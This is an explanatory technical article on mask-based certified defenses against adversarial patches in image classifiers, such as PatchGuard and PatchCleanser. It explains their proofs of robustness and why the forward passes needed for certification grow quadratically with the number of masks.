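# Reducing forward passes in mask-based certified defenses against adversarial patches

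## Adversarial patches, masks and what a certificate guarantees

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make an image classifier return the wrong label. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Mask-based certified defenses cover parts of the image with blank squares, run the classifier on each covered copy and compare the resulting labels. For some images, they also provide a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the final answer. Their drawback is the amount of computation they need, which researchers measure in forward passes, or runs of a neural network on one input. An unprotected classifier needs one forward pass per image, while a mask-based defense can need hundreds.

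### The attacker

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack with patterns that anyone can print, place in a scene and photograph. Even small patches made classifiers report the attacker's chosen class regardless of what else was in view, and the attacker did not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the type of classifier. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) put a 42 by 42 pixel square, about 2% of a 299 by 299 image, near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. In 79% of trials, the network assigned the attacker's class a confidence of at least 90%. Those squares could hold values outside the range of real pixels, so nobody could have printed them.

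Printed patches do less damage to commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Some functions failed every time, but 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car showed no effect. One likely reason is that these systems keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work at every moment of the approach. The attackers also had no access to the cars' models, so they built their patches against public models and relied on the effect carrying over.

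Research on certified defenses assumes a much stronger attacker. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), the masking defense on which most later work builds, defines the usual threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may do. The attacker knows the defense and all the parameters of the network, and may place one square anywhere on the image and fill it with any pixel values. Tests mostly use ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a size of 224 by 224 pixels. The standard patch is a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image.

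In symbols, let x be the clean image and r a grid of the same size that holds 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The attacker can produce any image of the form

r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ is any image whatever. The square fits at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and with ordinary 8-bit colour each position allows roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ different fillings. Nobody can try them all.

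The defender has to fix the largest patch size in advance, and the guarantee does not hold for a bigger patch. As Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, a guarantee against squares also holds for every shape that fits inside one, because an attacker may leave part of the square unchanged. It does not cover a long thin strip of the same area, which would not fit. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, the share of images they could prove safe, in a sample of 500 from ImageNet, fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

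### From surviving attacks to proof

A defense that withstands one attack can still fail against another, as Chiang and colleagues showed with two defenses that had no proofs of robustness. Local Gradient Smoothing damps the parts of an image where pixel values change abruptly, as they tend to do inside a patch. Digital Watermarking blanks out regions where the classifier's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Against a standard attack with a 42 by 42 patch, ImageNet classifiers with these defenses kept accuracies of 78% and 56%, respectively. When Chiang and colleagues adapted the attack to account for each defense's processing step, the accuracies dropped to 14% and 13%. Even the adapted attack was weak, because it placed patches only in the corners of the image.

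*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks still substantially bypass existing defenses for object detectors, which are networks that locate and name things in a picture. The attacks easily defeated one defense, SAC, but not another, PAD. Like the 78% above, PAD's accuracy under these attacks is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, since a stronger attack may lower it.

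A certificate gives a lower bound. For a clean image x with correct label y, it is a proof that the defended classifier D satisfies

D(x′) = y for every image x′ that the attacker can make from x.

A certificate covers every patch the threat model allows, including patches from attacks that nobody has invented yet. These patches cannot be checked one at a time, so the proof relies on a finite number of checks on the clean image that together imply the guarantee. In a masking defense, those checks are predictions on masked copies of the image.

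Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the checks succeed. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image. On those images, the defended classifier returns the right label wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever it contains. The classifier mislabels some of the other 37.9% even without a patch. On the rest, the checks failed, so a successful patch may or may not exist.

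The checks compare predictions with the correct label, so researchers can run them only on labelled test images, and images from a deployed camera have no labels. Certified accuracy is therefore an estimate of how the deployed classifier would fare against a worst-case attacker, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the network's own prediction in place of the missing label does not solve this. If a patch added to a certified image fools the undefended network, one of the masks covers the patch and restores the original label. The check then fails because this label differs from the network's prediction on the unmasked image. The defense still returns the correct label, but without a certificate.

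Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly, shows how much the defense reduces accuracy in ordinary use. With PatchCleanser, a vision transformer scores 83.9% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% without any defense. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can fill the patch with the original pixels, but it can be far lower. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, ran PatchCleanser with two normally trained networks on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy was 93.8% and 96.1%, while certified accuracy was 1.7% and 4.8%. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

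When the same researchers applied real patches, accuracy with the defense was 72.8% for the first network and 74.6% for the second. The first network's accuracy under the worst attack therefore lies between 1.7% and 72.8%. It is probably below 72.8%, since the patches targeted the network without its defense.

### One mask hides the patch, but which?

Xiang and Mittal, in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain masking with a photograph of a dog that has an adversarial patch in its upper left corner. Suppose the defender lays a grey square, larger than the patch, over that corner and runs the classifier. Every pixel the attacker set is gone. The masked picture is identical to the one the defender would get by masking the clean photograph in the same place:

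x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

with m the mask, 0 where it covers and 1 elsewhere. The attacker has no influence on this prediction, and a classifier that can recognise a partly covered dog will answer "dog".

The defender does not know where the patch is, so it tries the mask in many places, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the attacker put it. A set of masks with this property is called a covering mask set, and n is the number of masks in it. Classifying the image under each mask gives n labels, perhaps one "dog", one "fox" and many "cat". At least one of these labels is free of the attacker's influence, but the labels alone do not show which. The majority label is unreliable because the attacker can sway every prediction in which some of the patch is still visible. A label that disagrees with the majority is also unreliable. Both "dog" and "fox" disagree with it here, and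 even on an image without a patch, a mask over the dog's head may be enough to produce a stray label.

Masked predictions usually agree on clean images, so a defender can still raise an alarm when they disagree. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea. If an attacker patches an image that the defense can certify, either the patch fails and the label is right, or the predictions conflict and the system raises an alarm and declines to classify.

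This guarantee is called detection. An attacker can still force an alarm on every image, which Xiang and colleagues consider a serious weakness when no human can step in, as in a fully driverless car. Recovery is the stronger guarantee that the system returns the correct label despite the patch. PatchCleanser achieves it by adding a second mask to settle disagreements among the predictions from the first round of masking.

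Certified percentages for detection and recovery are not directly comparable. Using the same masks on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified detection for as many as 74.3% of images with the Minority Reports method, and recovery for about 62% with their own. The difference is partly because detection is an easier task, and partly because tuning the detector can raise its certified percentage while lowering its clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of around 84%, both methods certify roughly 60% of images.

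### Why each mask needs its own run

In most classifiers, information spreads too far for a defense to run the network once and then work out with little computation what each mask would change. A network turns an image into features, which are numbers that describe parts of the picture, and refines them layer by layer. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a convolutional network in which each feature depends on a 3 by 3 block of the layer below. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer and 5 by 5 after two, and it keeps growing with depth.

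The size of the receptive field determines how many features a patch can corrupt. For a patch p pixels wide, receptive fields r pixels wide and a distance of s pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields, the patch reaches at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each side of the grid, where the brackets mean rounding up. Small fields keep the damage local. They also give each feature little to go on, and accuracy suffers, which is why the most accurate classifiers have large ones.

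In a vision transformer the spread is immediate. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The paper calls these squares patches, but here the word always means the attacker's region. A 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each square has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token, and the network adds information about the square's position. One further token represents no square, and the network predicts the label from its final state. ViT-B/16, the model most of the defenses use, passes these tokens through 12 layers.

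In each attention layer, the network computes how much each token should contribute to every other token, then updates each one with a weighted mixture of information from all of them. Every token's receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first attention layer onwards. By the formula above with r = s = 16, a 32 by 32 patch touches at most 3 × 3 = 9 of the 196 tokens before that layer, but it can influence all 196 afterwards.

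A mask's effect spreads in the same way. Covering one corner of the image can change every token in every later layer, so the defender has to run the entire network again for each mask. A 24 by 24 pixel mask has about 40,000 possible positions on a 224 by 224 image. PatchCleanser uses far fewer and larger masks, 36 by default, but still needs at least 36 forward passes to classify each image.

The number of forward passes does not depend on the machine, but it counts a pass through a small network the same as a pass through a large one. Papers therefore also report throughput, the number of images a defended model classifies per second on stated hardware. Spreading the masked copies over several processors produces each answer sooner but does not reduce the total computation. Xiang, Wu and colleagues estimate that many certified defenses need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended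 model at inference. Certification can need even more, because a proof of recovery has to cover pairs of masks as well as single masks. With 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues needed 666 forward passes for every traffic sign, and they evaluated 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

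## Early defenses: one pass with low accuracy, or hundreds of passes (2020–2021)

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is older than PatchCleanser. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defense, which computes, layer by layer, the range of values each part of a network could take under attack. It needs a separate forward pass for every possible patch position (Metzen and Yatsura, *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, 2021). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the defense had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5-by-5-pixel patches.

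The next defenses were more accurate. Some classify many partial views of the image, which requires one forward pass per view. Others make a single pass through a network whose features each depend on a small area of the image, which reduces accuracy.

### Voting on strips of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, keep one vertical strip of the image, blank out the rest and classify the result. They repeat this with the strip starting at every column, wrapping around at the edge, so an image 32 pixels wide takes 32 forward passes. On each pass the classifier can vote for one label, several or none, and the label with the most votes wins. There are few enough strips to classify them all, so the vote count is exact, whereas an earlier method of theirs classified 10,000 to 100,000 random selections of pixels and could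 only estimate the outcome of the vote.

Suppose the patch is p pixels wide and starts at column i, and each strip is r pixels wide. A strip overlaps the patch only if it starts somewhere from column i − r + 1 to column i + p − 1. The number of strips the patch can touch is therefore

k = p + r − 1.

All other strips look the same with and without the patch, so their votes cannot change. At worst, the attacker takes k votes from the winner and gives them all to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2k. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up on the clean image, the winner is safe whenever

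n₁ − n₂ > 2k.

A lead of exactly 2k is also enough if ties go to the winner.

On CIFAR-10, with p = 5 and r = 4, a patch touches 8 of the 32 strips, so the lead must exceed 16. If 25 strips vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the lead is 18, and "cat" still wins 17 to 15 after an attacker changes 8 votes. If the vote is 23 to 9, the lead is only 14, and changing 8 votes would let "dog" win 17 to 15. The image then gets no certificate, even if no real patch could change all eight votes. With these settings, Levine and Feizi reached a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6%.

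ImageNet is much harder. The images were 299 pixels wide, the patch 42 and the strips 25, so each strip shows about 8% of the image and a patch touches 66 strips. The correct class must therefore lead by more than 132 votes. If every strip casts one vote and all the wrong votes go to the same class, at least 216 of the 299 strips must be classified correctly. Clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy 13.9%. Each image took about 2.5 seconds of processing on one graphics card.

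Strips also give poor protection against wide, flat patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel tall touches 27 of the 32 strips on a CIFAR-10 image, so the lead would have to exceed 54 votes, but the largest possible lead with 32 strips is 32. Metzen and Yatsura found that certified accuracy fell close to zero for such patches, so they do not count strip voting as a general defense. Small square blocks avoid this problem, but a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 block positions. In Levine and Feizi's timings, 5,000 images took 31 seconds with strips and 851 seconds with blocks.

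### Small receptive fields and a single pass

A single forward pass can supply all the local votes if each of the network's final features depends on only a small area of the image. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, has this property. They designed it to make a network's decisions easier to explain, not to resist attacks. BagNet modifies ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by replacing many of its 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not widen the receptive field. In BagNet-17, each final feature depends on a square of 17 × 17 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image yields a grid of 26 × 26 = 676 features. The network computes a score for each class from every feature, then predicts the class with the highest average score.

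*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the earlier bound, ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉, on the number of features a patch can corrupt along each side. The bound follows from much the same count as for strips. A receptive field r pixels wide overlaps the patch from p + r − 1 consecutive starting positions, but fields start only every s pixels. For a 32-pixel patch and BagNet-17, where s = 8, this gives (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features per side. The patch can therefore corrupt at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 features, or about 5%. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the image.

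The bound limits how many features the attacker controls but not how large their scores can be. When Xiang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, the share of local features that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, yet the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patch had produced extremely high scores that dominated the average. A defense therefore also has to limit how much each corrupted feature can contribute.

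*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits every score to the range from −1 to 1. At worst, a corrupted feature then counts −1 for the correct class and +1 for a rival, a difference of 2. The certificate holds if the correct class leads by more than 2k on the features outside the patch's reach, where k is now the number of features the patch can reach. For 36 corrupted features, the lead must exceed 72.

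PatchGuard removes suspicious features instead. For each class in turn, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the window of 6 by 6 features with the highest total for that class, deletes the window and adds up the rest. The class with the highest remaining total wins. To see why this works, let t be a wrong class's total outside the window that the patch occupies, and let e be the amount the attacker creates inside it. The defense deletes the window with the highest total, e′, so e′ is at least as large as e, and what remains is

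t + e − e′ ≤ t.

The wrong class ends up with no more evidence than it already had outside the patch, however large the attacker makes its scores. The attacker can still hurt the correct class by setting its scores inside the patch to zero, after which the defense deletes a second window of genuine evidence. The certificate holds if, for each of the 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions of the corrupted window, no other class's total exceeds what the correct class has left after both losses. Checking this requires only addition on features that the network has already computed, so certification takes one forward pass, as prediction does.

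Checking each position separately also rescues images that the vote-margin condition rejects. Xiang and colleagues give the example of eleven votes in a row,

right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right,

with a patch that can change any three neighbours. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, short of the 6 that the condition demands. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can overturn only two right ones, and the correct label still wins by 6 to 5.

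Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert uses this too. It turns every score into 0 or 1 and certifies an image if, for every patch position, the correct class's lead on the unaffected features is larger than the number of affected features. This condition certified 22.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 18.9% for the vote-margin condition on the same network. Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network directly for a large margin. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy and took 43 seconds to certify 10,000 images, while block voting took 788 seconds. Strip voting took 28 seconds despite needing 32 passes per image, probably because its network has less than half as many parameters.

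Training mattered at least as much for PatchGuard. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 13.3% to 26.0% when Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-17 with the strongest window of evidence for the correct class masked out.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) returns to voting on strips, using a vision transformer. It criticises PatchGuard's guarantee as brittle because the guarantee fails if the patch is even slightly larger than expected. A larger patch corrupts features outside the deleted window, and nothing limits their scores. A larger window allows for larger patches, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues used a window meant for patches covering 4.5% of the image against patches covering 1%. Certified accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.6%.

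### What the single pass costs in accuracy

The table gives Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet results for a square patch covering 2% of the image. They measured the times on ImageNette with one graphics card.

| Defense | Forward passes per image | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 1 | 11.8 ms | 76.1% | – |
| Clipped BagNet | 1 | – | 49.5% | 7.1% |
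| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 1 | 16.6 ms | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| De-Randomized Smoothing (strips) | 299 | 387.9 ms | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 299 | 404.4 ms | 43.6% | 15.7% |

On ImageNet, PatchGuard is 24 times as fast with BagNet-17 as with strips, and more accurate. On CIFAR-10, strips give higher certified accuracy (57.7% against 47.3%) at nearly the same clean accuracy. All of these defenses are far less accurate on ImageNet than the undefended network, which reaches 76.1%.

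The times also show that the number of forward passes can be a poor guide to running time. The 299 passes took only 33 times as long as one pass through ResNet-50, probably because a graphics card can process many copies of the image together. A pass through BagNet can also take longer than one through ResNet-50, because BagNet shrinks the image less on its way through the layers. With batches of 64 images, Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50. But Xiang and colleagues measured nearly equal times per image, 12.1 milliseconds for BagNet and 11.8 for ResNet-50.

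Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from the small receptive fields. BagNet-17 without any defense classifies 56.5% of ImageNet correctly, so PatchGuard's masking removes only about two more points. Each feature is computed from a 17 by 17 pixel fragment, and many fragments are ambiguous without the rest of the scene. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, since people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys count as evidence for a handheld computer. Averaging across fragments then discards the arrangement of the parts, so five loose wheels provide stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

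Larger receptive fields recover some of this accuracy but let the patch affect more features. By the formula above, a 32-pixel patch corrupts up to 5 features per side with 9-pixel-wide fields and up to 8 with 33-pixel-wide fields. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 6.2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues found that widening the fields from 9 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 87.9% but cut certified accuracy from 37.5% to 20.6%.

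### One sliding mask and an alarm

The Minority Reports defense of McCoyd and colleagues slides a single mask across the image, leaving most of it visible, and classifies the image at each mask position. It uses an ordinary network, whose receptive fields can be any size. Its accuracy is high, but it needs one forward pass per mask position and guarantees only detection.

One round of masks is enough for that guarantee. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label under every mask on the clean image. After an attack, the mask that hides the patch still yields that label, so any wrong prediction conflicts with it and triggers the alarm. Certifying an image therefore takes n forward passes for n masks, the same number as classifying it.

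Raising an alarm at every disagreement would cause too many alarms on clean images, so McCoyd and colleagues look for clusters of predictions that agree. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and a 5 by 5 patch, they move a 7 by 7 mask one pixel at a time, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, each of nine neighbouring masks completely covers a typical patch. A 3 by 3 group of predictions counts as a vote for a label only if all nine agree, and the defense raises an alarm when two different labels receive votes. The certificate now requires the predictions in every group to agree on the correct label for the clean image. Only one of the 484 masks fully covers a patch in the corner, so this version protects the corners only if masks can also extend past the edge of the image.

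The full defense replaces unanimity with a threshold on the group's average confidence, excluding the lowest value. A high threshold produces few false alarms but also few certificates. On CIFAR-10, where the same mask has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, the strictest of three reported settings gave 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy, so nearly every image that the defense handled correctly also had a certificate. The most lenient gave 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy, compared with 92.5% clean accuracy for the underlying network alone. McCoyd and colleagues trained that network on images with a random square blanked out and report that the defense is extremely ineffective without this step.

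They did not test on ImageNet. For a 32-pixel patch, moving the mask one pixel at a time over a 224 by 224 image would take 191 × 191 = 36,481 forward passes. For larger images, they propose moving the mask s pixels at a time and widening it to p + 3s pixels, where p is the patch width, so that nine masks still hide the patch. Steps of 8 pixels require a 56-pixel mask and 484 passes. Steps of 16 require only 100 passes, but each mask then covers about 13% of the image, which makes the correct label harder to recognise.

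## Double masking and why its forward passes grow quadratically (2021–2022)

PatchCleanser uses an ordinary, accurate classifier with large receptive fields and guarantees the right label rather than raising an alarm. Earlier defenses did only one or the other. Xiang and colleagues released PatchCleanser in 2021 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. Its procedure, double masking, must check every pair of masks to certify an image, so the number of forward passes grows with the square of the number of masks.

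### Three ways to reach a label

The defense takes any image classifier F and a covering mask set of n masks, 36 by default. It classifies the image under each mask alone, which gives n labels, and then proceeds as follows:

1. If all n labels are the same, it returns that label. This is the agreement exit.
2. Otherwise it finds the most frequent label, called the majority label even if it has less than half the votes. Every mask that gave a different label is a disagreer. The defense takes the disagreers one at a time, keeps that mask in place, adds each of the n masks as a second mask and classifies the n results. If all n labels match the disagreer's own label, it returns that label. This is the disagreer exit.
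3. If no disagreer passes this test, it returns the majority label. This is the majority exit.

Suppose 34 of the 36 first-round masks on Xiang and Mittal's photograph of the patched dog give "cat", one gives "dog" and one gives "fox". The "dog" mask hides the patch, and a second mask seldom stops the classifier from recognising a dog, so all 36 second-round labels are "dog" and the defense returns "dog". The "fox" mask leaves the patch visible. One of its 36 second masks hides the patch and changes the label from "fox" to "dog", so the defense discards "fox".

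The defense can therefore return a label with one vote over a label with 34. Masks sometimes produce stray labels on clean images too, so a lenient test could cause errors there. The defense returns a stray label only if the classifier still predicts it under all 36 second masks. Otherwise, it returns the majority label, which is usually right on a clean image.

### Why two-mask correctness implies recovery

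Let x be a clean image with correct label y. The classifier has two-mask correctness on x if

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and every m₁ in the mask set.

The two masks may be the same. Applying a mask twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the condition also requires the right label when each mask is applied alone.

Now let x′ be any image the attacker can make from x. The mask set is covering, so it contains at least one mask that hides the whole patch. Call this mask m\*. Once m\* is in place, x and x′ look the same, even after the defense adds any other mask m:

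x′ ⊙ m ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m ⊙ m\*.

Two-mask correctness guarantees that the classifier assigns the label y to the right-hand image, so the prediction is correct whenever m\* is one of the two masks, whatever the patch contains. Therefore, none of the three exits can return a wrong label.

At the agreement exit, all first-round labels are the same. One of them, the label from m\*, is y, so they are all y.

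At the disagreer exit, the defense returns the label of some mask m because all n second masks reproduced it. One of those second masks was m\*, which gives y, so the returned label must be y.

The defense can reach the majority exit only if the majority label is y. If the majority label were wrong, m\*, which gave y in the first round, would be a disagreer. With m\* in place, every second mask gives y, so m\* would pass the test and the defense would return y at the disagreer exit.

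Nothing in this argument limits how many predictions the attacker controls. It holds even if 35 of the 36 first-round labels are wrong.

The attacker chooses the patch's position, and any mask in the set can be the proof's m\*, depending on that position. The certificate has to cover every position, so the classifier must be right under every pair of masks. If the defender knew where the patch was, the proof would need only the n pairs that include m\*.

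A single failing pair can be enough for an attack, as the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021) outlines in notes published with PatchCleanser's code. Suppose the classifier is wrong when masks a and b are both in place, and the attacker puts the patch where a hides it. Mask a then fails its second-round test because adding b changes the label. If the patch also makes most of the other masks give the same wrong label, the defense returns that label at the majority exit. The group suggests that this "shouldn't be too hard". However, two-mask correctness is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, so a failing pair does not prove that a working patch exists.

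### How many masks cover the image

A patch p pixels wide can start at any of w − p + 1 columns in an image w pixels wide. A mask hides the patch if it covers every column the patch occupies. A mask s − 1 pixels wider than the patch can therefore hide it at s neighbouring starting columns. If the left edges of the masks are s pixels apart, some mask hides the patch wherever it starts.

Let k now stand for the number of masks along each side of the image. Together they handle k × s starting columns, which must be at least w − p + 1. This gives

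s = ⌈(w − p + 1) / k⌉

mask width = p + s − 1.

The last mask touches the far edge, even if this places it closer than s pixels to its neighbour. On a six-pixel row with a two-pixel patch, for example, a spacing of 1 needs five masks of width 2. A spacing of 2 needs three masks of width 3, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3. The defender applies the same rule vertically, so a square grid has n = k² masks.

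A 32-pixel patch can start at any of 193 columns in a 224-pixel image. With k = 6, the spacing is 193 / 6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Their left edges lie at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and the full set has 36 masks. With k = 3, the spacing is 65, which gives 9 masks of 96 pixels. With k = 2, the spacing is 97, which gives 4 masks of 128 pixels. A spacing of 1 allows masks no larger than the patch but requires one for each of the 37,249 patch positions.

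This construction needs fewer mask positions than the coarse grid of the Minority Reports defense, where nine masks must cover each patch. With masks 80 pixels wide, Minority Reports uses 100 positions and PatchCleanser uses 16.

Using fewer masks requires larger ones, which hide more of the object. A single mask covers 8% of the image with k = 6, 18% with k = 3 and 33% with k = 2. Two masks together can cover up to 16%, 37% and 63% for the same values of k, and the classifier has to label the image correctly under every pair.

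A larger patch does not increase the number of passes, because the defender can keep k fixed and widen the masks. Using 36 masks throughout, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a 64-by-64-pixel patch, which required masks 90 pixels wide. Against a 112-by-112-pixel patch, half the width of the image, the masks were 130 pixels wide and certified accuracy was 20.5%, although clean accuracy stayed above 80%.

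### Counting forward passes

Certification checks all pairs of masks. There are n² ordered pairs, but masking with a and then b gives the same image as masking with b and then a. The number of distinct images is

n(n − 1)/2 + n = n(n + 1)/2,

where the first term counts pairs of different masks and the second counts single masks. With 36 masks this is 630 + 36 = 666 passes, the number Saxena and colleagues needed for each traffic sign. With 9 masks it is 45. PatchCleanser's published pseudocode loops over all ordered pairs, which would take 1,296 and 81 passes if someone implemented it literally. The released code skips the duplicates.

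Since n = k², the number of forward passes needed for certification grows with roughly the fourth power of k. Going from 3 to 6 masks per side quadruples the number of masks and multiplies the passes by almost 15. With a spacing of 1, certifying one image would take about 694 million passes.

A certification program can stop at the first wrong label, so only certified images need all 666 passes. The released code runs all of them for every image anyway and stores the labels, which can also be used to compute the defense's output on the clean image without running the classifier again. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this takes 33.3 million passes. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group estimates that they take 38 to 40 hours on one graphics card with the vision transformer, or 16 to 17 hours with a ResNet. Xiang and colleagues offer the stored ImageNet predictions for download so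 that others don't have to repeat the computation.

Classifying an image costs much less. If the first-round labels agree, the defense stops after n passes, or 36 by default. If d masks disagree with the majority, each of them can require up to n more passes, for a total of at most

n + dn.

In the dog example, d is 2. The defense finishes after 36 + 36 = 72 passes if it tests the "dog" mask first, and needs at most 108 if it tests the "fox" mask first. The released code usually needs fewer because it drops a disagreeing mask as soon as adding a second mask changes the label.

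The number of forward passes is quadratic in the worst case. If all n masks gave different labels, one would count as the majority and the other n − 1 as disagreers, so the formula would give n + (n − 1)n = n² passes. Storing predictions avoids classifying the same masked image twice, which reduces the total to at most n(n + 1)/2.

| Masks per side | Masks (n) | Mask width | Passes to classify, all labels agree | Passes to classify, one disagreer (at most) | Passes to classify, worst case without storing | Passes to certify |
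|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 pixels | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 96 pixels | 9 | 18 | 81 | 45 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 pixels | 36 | 72 | 1,296 | 666 |

Clean images rarely need close to the worst-case number of forward passes. On one graphics card, Xiang and colleagues measured 672.4 milliseconds per ImageNet image for PatchCleanser with 36 masks, and 16.7 milliseconds for the same vision transformer without a defense. The defense therefore takes about as long as 40 forward passes. The first round uses 36 of these, so the second round adds about four on average.

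An attacked image can require more forward passes because a successful patch produces at least one disagreer. An attacker who cannot change the final label might still slow the system down by provoking many different labels. Challenger masking, a variant in the same paper, keeps the number of passes proportional to n even in the worst case, but slightly lowers clean accuracy.

### Who pays the quadratic cost

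Certification requires the true label, so researchers run its quadratic number of forward passes when they evaluate the defense. They do this for each test image, and again whenever they change the network, the masks or the patch size. A deployed system runs only the classification procedure, which takes 36 passes for an undisputed image. Halving the passes for certification would speed up experiments but not the deployed system.

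Later papers often don't distinguish between the two costs. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense with a single round of masks and compares its O(n) cost with an "O(n²) inference cost" for PatchCleanser. The quadratic figure is correct for certification and for the worst case of classification, but PatchCleanser also takes n passes on a clean image whose first-round labels agree. Xiang and colleagues state in their own paper that the cost is proportional to n when the number of disagreers is bounded by a small constant, which they call the usual case for clean images, and quadratic at worst.

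PatchCleanser's masks form a fixed grid, and the documentation that Xiang and colleagues submitted with their code describes the algorithms as deterministic. Rounding on different hardware should change the results of repeated runs by less than 0.1%. But Lyu and colleagues also describe the masks as randomized and blame this randomness for some failed certificates.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified patch defenses to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, contains a milder version of the same confusion. It summarizes double-masking inference as covering the image with pairs of masks drawn from the set of all pairs. A reader could conclude that every classification requires all the pairs, but the defense uses pairs only when the single-mask predictions disagree, and then only pairs that include a disagreeing mask.

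Published speeds add to the confusion because they usually leave out certification. In PatchCURE, a later defense, Xiang and colleagues measure efficiency as throughput. This is the right measure for deployment, but it doesn't include the time taken to compute the certified accuracy reported next to it.

### Other shapes and several patches

The proof requires only that some mask hides the whole patch, so it works for any set of patches that the defender can build a covering mask set for. The number of forward passes depends on how many masks the covering set needs.

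Xiang and colleagues use six shapes to protect against every rectangle of up to 1% of the image's pixels (about 502): 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. Every allowed rectangle fits inside one of them. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 502 / 6 ≈ 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 shape. The defender builds a mask set for each shape and merges the six sets. With the 32-pixel spacing in the released code, this gives 168 masks. An undisputed image takes 168 passes. A certificate takes 168 × 169 / 2 = 14,196, about 21 times as many as a certificate for a square patch with the default masks.

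Defending against several patches takes far more forward passes. Against K patches, the defender replaces each single mask with a combination of K masks, so that at least one combination hides all the patches. The proof is unchanged, with m\* now denoting that combination. But two-mask correctness applies to pairs of combinations, so the classifier must be correct under up to 2K masks at once. Zhou and colleagues give the same rule for two patches, where detection requires combinations of two masks and recovery requires combinations of four.

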